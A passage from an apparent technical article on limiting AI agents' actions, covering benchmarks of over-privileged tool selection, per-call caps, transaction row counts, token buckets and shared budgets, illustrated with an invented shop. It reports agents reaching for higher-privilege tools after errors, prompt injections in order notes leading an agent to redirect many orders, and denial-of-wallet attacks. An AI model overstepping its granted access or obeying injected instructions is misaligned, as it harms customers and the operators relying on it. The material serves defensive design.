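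Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the model used a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The rates ranged from 2.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B. In the 83 database scenarios, they ranged from 1.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 67.5 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The mistake most like the false warehouse notice was acting on many users or records instead of one. It was generally the rarest of the benchmark's five types, but Qwen3-8B made it in 37 percent of the relevant scenarios.

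Tool errors had a large effect on how often agents used higher-privilege tools. GPT-5.2 chose one on its first call in only 5 scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in another 13, and after trying two in another 35. Because every lower-privilege tool fails at first, the headline rates describe how an agent behaves during an outage rather than in normal operation. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran the benchmark in October on eight models for *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), and switched the errors off for the three smallest. Without errors, Qwen3-8B used a higher-privilege tool in 8.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 70.4 percent in their run with errors.

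The headline rates are too low in another respect. A model that tries each lower-privilege tool once and then uses a higher-privilege one doesn't count as over-privileged, even though a retry would have worked. Parkinson and colleagues also counted these cases. The table compares the seven models that both studies tested, and its last column includes any use of a higher-privilege tool.

| Model | Over-privileged, all scenarios (June) | Over-privileged, database scenarios (June) | Any higher-privilege tool (October) |
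|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.2% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 15.0% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 26.5% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 30.1% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 67.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 66.3% | 70.4% |

Llama often called a nonexistent tool after an error, which ended the run, so its low figure in October is not a sign of restraint.

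Instructions helped, but not enough. Yang and colleagues told models to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before escalating, but the effect weakened as errors accumulated. Parkinson and colleagues combined the same instruction with a label on each tool showing its privilege level. For Qwen3.5-397B, this cut early use of higher-privilege tools from 38.4 to 2.9 percent of scenarios, but the model still used one at some point in 39.3 percent.

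Further training on similar scenarios reduced Qwen3-8B's over-privileged choices from 64.9 to 27.0 percent, with little change in its general abilities. One general safety training method raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B refused from 22 to 86 percent, but the model's over-privileged choices also rose, from 50 to 61 percent. Refusing harmful requests and choosing the tool with fewer privileges for harmless ones seem to be separate skills.

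Convenience may be a cause, as well as errors. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on email, file and online shopping tasks. The models had to choose from 20 "skills", which are written procedures for a type of task. They failed in 36 to 53 percent of cases, almost always by choosing a skill with more privilege than the task needed. Broader options in this benchmark are convenient because they usually require fewer details from the model.

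### Removing the broader tool, and what then fails

Neither instructions nor training brought these rates close enough to zero to protect 200,000 records. If a narrow tool is enough for the job, the shop should remove the broader one instead of relying on the agent to avoid it.

In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) measured the effect of hiding tools from an agent with a library of 100. In place of a model, they used a simple program that obeyed every injected instruction if it could see the tool involved. Every attack succeeded when all the tools were visible, and also when the program saw only the ten that best matched the words of the request, because those ten still included dangerous tools. When each risky tool stayed hidden until the task required it and a trusted step had authorized it, no attack succeeded and the program still completed every task.

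Tests with seven real models gave the same result, with no successful attacks. This follows from the design, because an agent can't call a hidden tool if the software also refuses calls to it by name. Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks and attacks themselves, so their experiment is weak evidence of how often hiding tools would interfere with real work. With one poorly chosen setting, though, half the tasks that needed a risky tool failed because the tool never appeared.

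In a real shop, some tickets need more than the narrow tools can do. A customer may write from a new account about an order placed on an old one, or a depot may really move, so that 3,000 orders need a new address. After these cuts, the agent has to pass both cases to staff.

Other failures are easier to avoid. In the October rerun of ToolPrivBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a higher-privilege tool, but it completed only 19.9 percent of the tasks. It usually tried each lower-privilege tool once, received three temporary errors and reported that it couldn't finish. The program behind a narrow tool can retry after a temporary error before the model ever sees it. (For refunds, the program must first make sure that the failed attempt didn't pay out.)

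*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that designers should measure wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks they prevent. The shop can count the tickets its agent has to hand over and sort them by cause. If customers often write from a new account, a programmer can build a tool that links two accounts once the customer has logged in to both. AWS warns against the quicker fix of widening the agent's permissions after each access error without asking whether the agent should have had access.

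Refunds remain a problem even with a narrow tool and a strict row policy. An attacker can place a $500 order, receive it and send a ticket that persuades the agent to refund the full price. The database will allow the refund because the order belongs to the person who sent the ticket.

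## Setting limits on a single call

If the invented shop capped each refund at $50, the attacker with the $500 order would get $50 per call, and the worst overnight loss from refunds would fall from $3 million to $300,000. The attacker could still get the full $500 through ten refunds of $50, and only a limit on totals can prevent that. But a per-call cap is the easiest limit to build, because the program checks only one call at a time.

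### What a per-call cap can measure

A program can cap anything about a call that it can measure before the harm is done. These are the usual measures, with settings that the shop might choose (all invented):

| Measure | Setting for the shop | When the program can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Records changed | 5 orders | After the database runs the statement but before the changes are permanent |
| Records returned | 5 customers | While it reads the results |
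| Length of a list | 1 email recipient | Before the call |
| Money | $50 per refund | Before the call |
| Data scanned | 10 megabytes | Before the call, from an estimate |
| Running time | 2 seconds | While the call runs |

A limit on money is the simplest to check because the amount is usually one of the call's arguments. An article from O'Reilly gives the example of an invoice-approval agent with a $50,000 limit. When the agent proposes to pay $1.2 million, the program rejects the call before it reaches the payment system. The article recommends making this check in ordinary code, because an attacker could fool a second model in the same way as the first. It also warns against trusting an amount taken from outside text. If an email asks the company to "wire them their balance", the model may extract a figure, but the program should compare it with the balance in the company's own records.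 The shop's program should likewise look up what the customer paid instead of accepting the price in the ticket.

Even a simple cap can be wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains the rules that developers can set for agents' tool calls in its AgentCore service. Its example is meant to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule only allows amounts less than 500, so it would block a refund of exactly $500. That mistake is harmless, but confusing units could be worse. A cap of 5,000, meant as cents, allows a $5,000 refund if the tool counts in dollars. Testing the tool with refunds at the intended cap and just above it would reveal both mistakes.

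Caps on list length matter most for messages, since one email to 200,000 customers is a single call and changes no records. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes such a cap in Agentic Workflows, the company's system for running agents on code repositories. By default, a call can add at most 10 labels to an issue, and a call with a longer list fails without adding any. Counting entries isn't enough if one entry can stand for many people, as a mailing list address does.

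Caps on data scanned and running time mainly protect the database from overload and its owner from large bills. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, gives them a query tool that returns 100 rows by default and stops after 15 million steps of the database engine. Such limits are weak protection against an attacker, because a harmful call may require little work from the database, as with the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

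### Counting rows before the changes are permanent

The arguments of an update often don't reveal how many records it will change, because that depends on the data. The program can find out by running the update in a transaction, which is a group of database operations that take effect together or not at all:

1. The program opens a transaction.
2. It runs the update under the agent's database role.
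3. It reads the number of affected rows, which the database reports.
4. If the number is five or less, it commits the transaction, which makes the changes permanent. If the number is higher, it rolls the transaction back, which restores the old values, and returns a refusal to the model.

Suppose a company has 38 orders that the shop is still packing, and a marketplace seller has hidden an injection in a note on one of them. The row policy doesn't help here, because all 38 orders are the company's own. The injection leads the agent to redirect every one of them (all data invented):

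```sql
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL app.customer_id = '1003';

UPDATE orders SET delivery_address = '9 Dock Road'
  WHERE status = 'packing';
UPDATE 38

ROLLBACK;
```

The database replies "UPDATE 38". Since 38 is more than five, the program rolls back the update, and nobody else ever sees the new addresses.

The program itself must open and close the transaction. If the model can write free-form SQL, it may be able to add a COMMIT after the update, which would make the changes permanent before the program checks the count. A rollback also can't undo an email or a payment, so the program has to check those before it sends them.

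Even when an update is refused, the database does the full work of making the changes, and it locks the affected rows in the meantime. If a filter might match 200,000 orders and the cap is five, the program can first select and lock at most six matching rows. If it finds six, it refuses the call. Otherwise, it updates exactly the rows it has locked.

Counting first and updating later, without a lock, is less reliable. The program might count five matching orders, but if the customer places another before the update runs, the update could change six. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied it in agents, which may check a file and then act on it after someone has changed it. They built a benchmark of 66 tasks and tried three countermeasures: rewriting prompts, monitoring for changes and fusing tools. Together these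 only reduced the vulnerabilities in the agents' runs from 12 to 8 percent. For database rows, counting within the transaction avoids the problem because the count covers the rows that the update changed.

Estimates of data scanned have the same weakness. Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs* describes a "dry run" that estimates how much data a query would read in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. The estimate holds only if nobody modifies the tables before the query runs.

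### Refusing or truncating

Truncation is a bad choice for writes. If the program changed five of the 38 orders and left the other 33, instead of refusing the whole request, a genuine customer's parcels would go to two addresses, and the model might report that it had redirected them all. An attacker would still get as many orders as the cap allows.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, also favors refusal. In Agentic Workflows, the agent has no write permission and can only record requests for actions. A separate job checks these requests before it contacts GitHub's systems. If the agent has requested more actions of one type than the developer allows in a run, the job rejects the whole batch, on the reasoning that proceeding with weakened security is worse than failing.

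Truncation is more reasonable for reads, where part of the answer is often useful. The danger is that a model may not realize that rows are missing and may then act on the wrong record. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested this with 16 tasks, such as canceling Sophia Silva's flight when two reservations match that name. Each model had a search tool and a tool for an irreversible action, and Zhao and colleagues varied how much the search revealed about the second match. The table shows how often the models went ahead with the irreversible action:

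| What the search returned | 36 earlier models (average) | Three newest models (range) |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the second | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with the limit mentioned only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a total of 2 | 54% | 0% |
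| Both records | 20% | 0% |

Silent truncation misled every model because the result looked the same whether there were two matches or one. When the result included a total, the newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra) always opened the second record and then never acted. Many earlier models ignored the total. An instruction to do only what the user's words authorized reduced how often they did this from 54 to 9 percent, but it also made them less likely to act when there was only one match.

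Zhao and colleagues also added a customer with the same name and zip code as the one asking for help to a simulated retail support benchmark. When the lookup returned the wrong person first, the earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. A lookup that returned an account only if the street also matched kept task completion close to its usual level. The shop's row policy would prevent this mix-up.

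A truncated result should include the total number of rows, or at least a flag showing that more exist. ReToolSQL's query tool returns such a flag. If the total would take too long to compute, a program with a five-row limit can fetch six rows, return five and report that there are more.

A refusal needs a clear message too, since the ToolPrivBench results showed that models often turn to a more powerful tool after an error. The shop's message could state that the limit is five orders, that retrying won't help and that the ticket should go to staff. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes a cap of 100 files on each proposed code change. When an agent exceeds it, the error gives the number of files and the name of the setting that controls the limit. This helps developers, but it would be risky if the agent could edit its own settings.

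### What a record count misses

A cap on the number of records doesn't account for their value, since a mug and an $8,000 espresso machine each count as one record. Changing one row in a table of staff accounts may even change who is an administrator. If the data includes each record's value, the program can check it before committing the change. A PostgreSQL statement can end with a RETURNING clause, which makes the database return the affected rows, so the program can add up their prices and roll back if the total is too high. The agent shouldn't have any write access to something like administrator rights.

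Databases also leave some changes out of the count. In *psql reports back wrong number of affected rows*, Moller (2011) described deleting one row from a PostgreSQL table set up to cascade, meaning that deleting a row also deletes the rows that refer to it. Five other rows in the table referred to the deleted row, so PostgreSQL removed six rows, but it reported "DELETE 1". Tom Lane, a PostgreSQL developer, replied that the count doesn't include cascades.

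Johnston defended this behavior in the same discussion. If the database reported 1,000 deletions, a user couldn't tell whether the statement had matched 1,000 rows by mistake or one row with 999 dependent rows. This is a good argument when the user is checking a filter, but an action cap must also count the dependent rows, which PostgreSQL leaves out.

*Count The Number Of Rows Modified* documents a similar gap in SQLite, a small database that runs inside other programs. SQLite's counter excludes cascades and changes made by triggers, which are procedures the database runs automatically when a row changes. A second counter, described in *Total Number Of Rows Modified*, includes both, so a program can read it before and after a statement and use the difference. Neither counter would include effects outside the database, such as a courier booking that another program makes whenever an address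 changes. In PostgreSQL, the shop can set up its tables so that the database refuses to delete a row while others depend on it.

Schema changes, which alter the structure of the database, can delete a table without producing a row count. SQLite doesn't update its row counter for them, so a program that checked the counter after the agent deleted a table would read the count from the last ordinary change, which might well be 1. The program should therefore accept only certain types of statement, and the agent's role shouldn't own any tables.

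For reads, the main gap is aggregate queries, which combine many rows into one. If the agent can write free-form SQL and read the whole customer table, this query gets past any cap on rows:

```sql
SELECT string_agg(email, ', ') FROM customers;
```

The query returns a single row containing all 200,000 email addresses. At 25 bytes per address, that row would be about 5 megabytes, so a cap on result size would catch it. But a size cap can't catch an average or a total, which may depend on every row and still fit in a few bytes.

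*FactGate* deals with this by counting the stored facts that a result depends on as well as the values it displays. In its worked example, a query that displays six values depends on 12 facts. With this extra accounting, queries use 22 to 144 times the resources of direct ones. It also doesn't stop an agent from inferring a hidden number by repeatedly asking whether it is above a given value. Each answer takes up one row, and 64 answers are enough to find any 64-bit number.

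The PocketOS agent's request specified one storage volume and no individual records, so a cap on records or on the length of a list would have let it through. The only useful limit on such an operation is to block it unless a person approves each use.

### Limits in real products

The widely used databases MySQL and MongoDB document limits that a developer could use for an agent, as do the systems from Google Cloud, GitHub and AWS discussed above.

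| Product and feature | Limit on one call | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| MySQL, safe-updates mode | 1,000 rows returned; 1 million row combinations examined in a query across tables | MySQL cuts the result to 1,000 rows, or refuses the larger query |
| BigQuery, maximum bytes billed | A number of bytes set for each query | The query fails without charge |
| MongoDB, MCP server | 100 documents and 16 megabytes per read | The server returns a partial result |
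| GitHub, Agentic Workflows | 10 labels per call; 100 files per proposed code change | The call fails |
| AWS, AgentCore Policy | Any amount or value in the call's arguments that a rule can test | AgentCore refuses the call |

None of the database settings in the table caps the number of records that a single write can change. MySQL's safe-updates mode comes closest. It rejects an update or deletion unless the statement identifies rows by a key, such as an order number, or includes a LIMIT on how many to change. MySQL recommends the mode for beginners, and it catches someone who has forgotten to specify which rows to change. But the caller chooses the LIMIT and could set it to 200,000. Percona, a database company, notes that the condition "WHERE ID > 0" also satisfies the mode, although it normally matches every row. An agent that writes its own SQL could also turn the mode off, because it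 is a setting of the agent's own database session. The cap on returned rows doesn't apply when a query includes its own LIMIT.

BigQuery has a firmer limit. It estimates how much data a query will read and rejects the query if the estimate is over the limit. On clustered tables, which keep related rows together, the estimate can be higher than the actual amount, so BigQuery sometimes rejects a query that would have stayed within the limit. The limit is set in the query request, so the shop's program should set it, not the model. Adding a LIMIT clause to the query isn't a substitute, because it doesn't reduce the amount of data BigQuery reads from tables without clustering.

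MongoDB's limits apply to its MCP server, which connects agents to a database through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for tools. An agent can request fewer documents than the server's limit but can't get more, because the server applies the smaller number. MongoDB says the limits are meant to keep the server from running out of memory, but the defaults are high for data that someone might steal. At the shop's 10 calls a minute, 100 documents per call would let an attacker copy all 200,000 customer records in 3 hours and 20 minutes.

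These limits don't restrict writes. The server allows writes by default, although MongoDB advises users to keep it in read-only mode. The options listed for version 1.10.0 in the MCP Registry, a public directory of such servers, include a time limit for reads and a way to require user confirmation for chosen tools, but no cap on how many documents one write can change.

AgentCore refuses any call that no rule permits, which is the safer default. AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that ordinary rules can check only a call's arguments. They can check the amount of a refund but can't count the orders a filter will match, so the shop would still need the check within a transaction. AWS also offers "temporal" rules that refer to earlier calls. One example permits a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent has looked up within the past hour.

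### Choosing the number

The shop can start with its own history. Suppose it takes 10,000 past tickets and finds the largest number of records that each one touched in a single call. In 99.9 percent of tickets, the number is five or less, so a cap of five would refuse about ten. The table compares that cap with others, assuming 10 calls a minute and a row policy that has failed, so that the agent can reach every customer (all figures invented):

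| Cap per call | Tickets refused out of 10,000 | Records exposed or changed in half an hour | Time to read all 200,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,240 | 300 | 333 hours |
| 3 | 95 | 900 | 111 hours |
| 5 | 10 | 1,500 | 67 hours |
| 10 | 4 | 3,000 | 33 hours |
| 20 | 1 | 6,000 | 17 hours |

A cap of five looks like a good compromise. Raising it to ten would spare staff only six more tickets and double the possible damage. Lowering it to three would reduce the possible damage by 40 percent, but staff would have to handle 85 more tickets.

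Ten refusals are a small sample, so if large requests arrive independently, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 per 10,000 tickets. The shop should also read those ten tickets. Some may be large legitimate jobs, such as a company moving its offices, which staff can approve separately. In others, the agent may have fetched a customer's entire order history to answer a question about one mug, in which case the work needs a lower cap than the agent's past calls suggest.

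Past tickets show how much access the work needs, but not how much damage the shop can afford. To include that, the shop can rearrange the damage formula. Let L be the largest loss it will accept and v the harm per record, while r (calls per minute) and T (minutes until someone stops the agent) keep their meanings. The cap c should then satisfy:

c ≤ L / (v × r × T)

Suppose a misdirected order costs the shop $40, and the shop will accept a loss of up to $24,000 in half an hour. Then c can be at most 24,000 / (40 × 10 × 30), which is 2. The shop could use a cap of two for address changes and five for lookups, and have staff handle more of the address changes.

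The result depends heavily on T. If nobody notices the attack for 10 hours, a cap of two allows 12,000 misdirected orders, at a cost of $480,000. Even a cap of one allows 6,000, and any lower per-call cap would block address changes altogether.

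## Setting limits on totals across calls, sessions and agents

A budget limits the total across all calls in a night, whereas a lower per-call cap still lets an attacker make many calls before anyone notices. If each misdirected order costs $40, the invented shop can keep a night's loss within $24,000 by stopping address changes after 600 orders. That limit holds whether staff notice the attack after half an hour or 10 hours, and the shop can keep the per-call cap of five that suits its honest customers.

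Budgets are harder to build than per-call caps because they depend on an accurate record of earlier calls. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, gives the example of a rule that refuses any transfer that would raise a team's spending in the past 24 hours above a limit. The record can become inaccurate when several calls run at once, a call fails halfway, or one agent hands work to another.

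### The token bucket

The simplest budget is a counter that resets every day. Suppose the shop allows $2,000 of refunds a day and resets the counter at midnight. An attacker can take $2,000 shortly before midnight and another $2,000 shortly after, so the shop can lose twice its daily limit in one night.

A token bucket avoids this jump. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, describes it as a way to limit how fast a computer sends data, but it works equally well for database records. The program keeps a count of tokens, which grows at a steady rate r until it reaches the bucket's capacity C. A call that touches five records uses five tokens. If the bucket holds fewer than five, the program refuses the call.

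Over any period of length T, the agent can use only the tokens in the bucket at the start, which number at most C, and those that arrive during the period, which number at most rT. Therefore:

total records in time T ≤ C + rT

Suppose the shop gives customer lookups a bucket with C = 20 records and r = 10 records an hour. In eight hours, a manipulated agent can read at most 20 + 10 × 8 = 100 records. With only a per-call cap of five records, an agent making 10 calls a minute could read 24,000 in the same time. The bucket increases the time needed to copy all 200,000 records from 67 hours to more than two years.

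A morning with this bucket might go as follows (all figures invented):

| Time | Tokens before | Records requested | Result | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 20 | 20, in four calls | Allowed | 0 |
| 9:06 | 1 | 5 | Refused | 1 |
| 9:30 | 5 | 5 | Allowed | 0 |
| 12:00 | 20 | 3 | Allowed | 17 |

By noon the bucket would have collected 25 tokens, but it holds only 20. The capacity allows a short rush of tickets, and the refill rate sets the long-run average. These numbers would suit only a quiet shop. If legitimate tickets need 40 records in a typical hour, a refill rate of 10 would leave most customers waiting, so the shop would have to raise the rate and accept a higher worst case.

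A program can also require each call to draw from two buckets. The textbook chapter pairs a small, fast-filling bucket that limits short bursts with a larger, slow-filling one that limits the long-term average. The shop could use one bucket for the hour and another for the week.

Network equipment can drop traffic that exceeds the limit, delay it, or mark it and let it through. An agent that sorts tickets overnight can wait for more tokens. In a live chat, where a customer can't wait half an hour, the program should refuse the call and pass the ticket to staff. Marking the call and letting it through would not protect the records, since the attacker would already have them.

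### Sessions, customers and the whole shop

Developers often set a budget for each session, because the program already keeps the conversation's state there. But an attacker can open more sessions. If each session may read 20 records, an attacker who opens 100 sessions with malicious tickets can make the agent read 2,000. Similarly, N separate token buckets together allow N times the capacity and N times the refill rate of one bucket.

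A budget for each customer account has the same weakness if opening an account is free. Only a budget shared by all sessions and accounts sets a total that the attacker can't raise by opening more of them. Session budgets still help stop a single runaway conversation early, so each call should have to fit within every budget that applies to it.

*AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for payments by agents, checks each payment against rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals. If an agent has several policies, the payment goes ahead when any one of them allows it. An old policy with a $10,000 limit would therefore override a new one with a $2,000 limit. The human owner is responsible for not issuing policies that are too broad.

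The count also has to persist through a restart. If the shop's program keeps it only in memory, every crash gives the agent its full allowance again. The shop should store the count in a database table that the agent's role can't change.

### Simultaneous calls

In Peng's running example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day. At the same moment, two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit from different accounts. The program reads the total for the first request, finds 9 and allows it. Before that transfer finishes, the program reads the total for the second request, finds 9 again and allows that too. The team has now spent 11 credits, although each check was correct when the program made it.

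In a larger test, Peng sent 256 transfers against a budget with room for 50. When the program read the total first and then passed it to the check, about 80 transfers went through, both with a simple check and with Cedar, the policy language that AWS uses for its AgentCore rules. When the program kept the total locked from the check until the transfer had finished, exactly 50 went through.

Sub-agents that share a counter can cause the same error. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending on model use, taken from public reports about 21 software projects. Khan doesn't offer them as an estimate of how common overspending is, since the search covered only failures. In an experiment based on these cases, sub-agents with an unprotected counter exceeded their budget in all 30 runs, but never did so when the counter had an ordinary lock.

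For refunds, the shop can check and reduce the budget in one database statement (all data invented):

```sql
UPDATE budgets SET remaining = remaining - 50
  WHERE name = 'refunds' AND remaining >= 50;
UPDATE 1
```

"UPDATE 1" means that the budget had at least $50 left and the database has subtracted $50 from it. If two refunds arrive when exactly $50 remains, PostgreSQL makes the second wait for the first to commit and then checks the condition again. The second gets "UPDATE 0", and the program refuses that refund.

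A spending limit built into an agent product protects only the total that the product tracks. Peng simulated a purchasing workflow with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose guard kept each agent's daily running costs within the limit in every run. But the team's purchasing budget and stock levels were in a separate database, and the checks on them used outdated figures. On average, about 72 purchases went through, of which only 59 were valid.

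Locks slow down a busy system, especially if one lock covers every budget. When each operation took 10 milliseconds, Peng's prototype completed 53 operations a second with a single lock and 86 with a separate lock for each budget. Either design is fast enough for a shop whose agent makes 10 calls a minute.

### Reserving before acting and settling afterwards

The program may not know in advance how much of the budget a call will use. A lookup capped at five records might return one. The program can handle this in four steps:

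1. It works out the most that the call could use.
2. It reserves that amount, so no other call can use it.
3. It makes the call.
4. It charges what the call actually used and returns the rest to the budget.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software for running agents that separates a "preflight" check, which finds out whether a call would fit the budget, from a reservation, which holds the amount. With the check alone, simultaneous calls could each pass and together exceed the budget. The software also records each call to an outside service before making it, so that after a crash it can identify which calls might have gone through.

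Settling is harder when the service never replies, because the shop may not know whether a refund went out. Agent libOS returns the reserved amount only if it can establish that the call never started. If the call may have started and there is no better information about how much it used, the software charges the full reservation. It also doesn't blindly repeat such a call after a restart, because that could pay the customer twice.

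This may seem overcautious, but returning money to the budget after a timeout can break the limit. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with a budget for two payments, one each for workers A and B:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controlling program waits, decides that A has failed and returns A's share to the budget.
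4. B receives that share and makes a second payment.
5. A's original payment, which was only slow, goes through.

The workers have now made three payments on a budget for two. A longer timeout would make this rarer but couldn't rule it out, because a slow payment and a failed one look the same from outside. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the amount reserved until the payment service confirms either that the payment went through, or that the service never accepted the request and will reject it if it arrives later. If neither confirmation comes, the program has to write the amount off.

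Many payment services accept an idempotency key, a label that lets them recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once. The shop should use a separate key for each refund, so that a retry can't pay it twice. But these keys don't keep total refunds within the budget. In the example above, A's payment and B's second payment are different requests with different keys, so the service would rightly carry out both.

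Reservations also tie up money that isn't needed. This is a minor problem for refunds, where the amount is known in advance. It is worse for model calls, because their cost depends on the length of the answer, which nobody knows beforehand. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. A method that learned from earlier calls lowered the median reservation to about twice the actual cost. Measuring the input more exactly brought it close to the actual cost, but added one to two seconds to each call.

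### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

An agent that delegates part of its task can safely copy its permissions to its sub-agents, but not its budget. If $100 of the refund budget remains and two sub-agents each get a $100 budget, they can spend $200 between them. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore requires that the sub-agents' budgets add up to no more than the agent has left, and that the program update all of these budgets in one indivisible step.

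*Bounded Agents* (2026) applies such limits to more than money. Each session starts with six ceilings, including one on cumulative blast radius and one on the number of irreversible effects. The ceilings can only get lower as work passes from the user to an agent and on to its sub-agents, and the agents can't negotiate them.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that such a rule limits the total however many levels of agents there are. An agent with no sub-agents uses at most its own budget. An agent with sub-agents must cover both its own use and the budgets it hands out from the budget it received, so it and all agents below it stay within that amount. Applying this argument at each level shows that the whole tree stays within the top agent's budget. The proof holds only if retries draw on the existing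 budget instead of starting a new one.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a small Python library that splits budgets this way. Its sample refund agent may make 10 tool calls. If it hands four of them to another agent, it has six left, so the two together still have 10. Anything limited for the first agent must also be limited for the second.

Version 0.0.3 of Concordat had a bug that broke this rule by accepting negative amounts, so an agent with 10 calls could hand over −5 and end up with 10 − (−5) = 15. The same version let an agent continue after its dollar budget had run out. Sikaroudi fixed both bugs in version 0.0.4, which requires every amount to be finite and not negative.

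If the program filled in the amount in the shop's refund statement without checking it, a refund of −$50 would pass the condition and add $50 to the budget. Mellafe Zuvic's enforcement point had a similar gap, which let through a payment of "not a number". Tests of a budget should therefore include negative, zero, missing and enormous amounts.

Splitting a budget in advance can leave money with sub-agents that don't need it. If the shop divides $100 equally among 10 sub-agents, none of them can pay a $50 refund, even if none of the money has been spent. Zhang's software counts each operation against the budget of the agent that performs it and of every agent above it, so sub-agents can share a total without dividing it in advance.

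The drawback of a shared total is that every agent has to reach the record before it can spend. If the connection between two offices fails, agents in both can't safely go on spending the same $100. Zhu and Wang prove that agents can keep working through such a failure only if each side already has its own share. The invented shop's agent already needs the shop's one database to issue refunds, so a shared total is the simpler choice.

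### Limits on the number of calls

A program can also limit the number of calls, whatever they do. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such limits against "denial-of-wallet" attacks, which run up the victim's bill. In these attacks, a malicious tool returns a long result and encourages the model to call again. Each new call sends the growing conversation back to the model's provider, which charges for all of it. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40 at list prices, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive harmless one.

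The study used three preset levels. A "turn" is one response from the model, which may contain several calls:

| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns in a row with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Calls in one turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Calls in total | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Cost of the session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Each of the three presets also limited the size of the model's input and how fast it could grow. Every preset stopped all 41 recorded multi-turn attacks, but the growth limit usually triggered first, so this is weak evidence that the call limits work. The call limits matter more against an attacker who keeps each result small.

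The moderate preset allowed only five turns in a row, so it interrupted all 60 of the long, legitimate workflows in the test, which took 8 to 12 steps. When Zhang and colleagues enforced that limit only if the input was also growing quickly, it interrupted none of them.

The cost limit had a similar problem. On 24 other tasks, the agent finished 13 with a fixed limit of $0.10. It finished 22 when the program raised the limit to $0.13 or $0.16 after confirming that the agent had reached a milestone. The program checked the milestones itself instead of relying on the model's progress reports, which is essential if an attacker may be controlling the model. This comparison used only one model, but the approach would suit the shop. Its program could allow more lookups once the customer has logged in, for example, but not because the agent reports that it is nearly done.

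### Charging for loss that survives recovery

A limit on total records or calls counts every action equally, even though some are much harder to reverse. If the agent changes the address on an order that is still in the warehouse, staff can change it back, but a refund paid to an attacker is probably gone. A dollar limit doesn't solve this either, since a $500 order that the shop can still cancel puts less at risk than a $500 refund.

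*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, September 2026) proposes charging each action against a budget for the loss that would remain after every available attempt at recovery. Nobody knows this loss in advance, so the charge is a cautious estimate. In the paper's main simulation, a company recovers 75 percent of a purchase's value on average, but sometimes much less. The charge is 52 percent of the value, which covers the loss in 95 percent of cases. A $15,000 purchase therefore uses $7,800 of the budget, although the average loss is $3,750.

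The program keeps separate accounts for the agent, for the workflow it belongs to and for the whole company. When an agent proposes an action, the program does the following:

1. A trusted pricing service works out the charge c. The agent has no say in it.
2. For each of the three accounts, the program adds c to the charges already reserved and the charges already committed.
3. If the sum exceeds the budget of any account, the program refuses the action.
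4. Otherwise, it reserves c in all three accounts and returns a reservation number.

In other words, every account with budget B must satisfy:

reserved + committed + c ≤ B

The program carries out steps 2 to 4 as one indivisible operation, so simultaneous actions can't reserve the same part of the budget. It later confirms the reservation if the action goes ahead or cancels it if not. In a test on one machine, with the accounts kept in memory, reserving and confirming took 2.6 microseconds. A version that survives crashes would be slower.

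### Fifty purchasing agents and one price alert

Mohammadi tested the budget in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it can order. The company will accept a total loss of $250,000 in each period of 1,000 time steps. Normally, the agents buy at different times and use about 85 percent of the budget. Then a supplier's price alert gives them all a reason to buy, and for 50 steps each agent is 100 times as likely to propose a purchase. This produces about 125 proposals in those steps, compared with about 24 in the rest of the period.

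With only the limits on individual agents, the company exceeded its $250,000 limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average, even though no agent broke a rule. With the shared budget, the company stayed within its limit in every run, and its average loss was about 48 percent of the limit. The average was that low because the charge of 52 percent is about twice the average loss of 25 percent, so the budget fills up when actual losses are around half of it.

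The table shows the average loss as a multiple of the company's limit for fleets of different sizes:

| Number of agents | Limits on each agent only | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the limit | About 0.48 |
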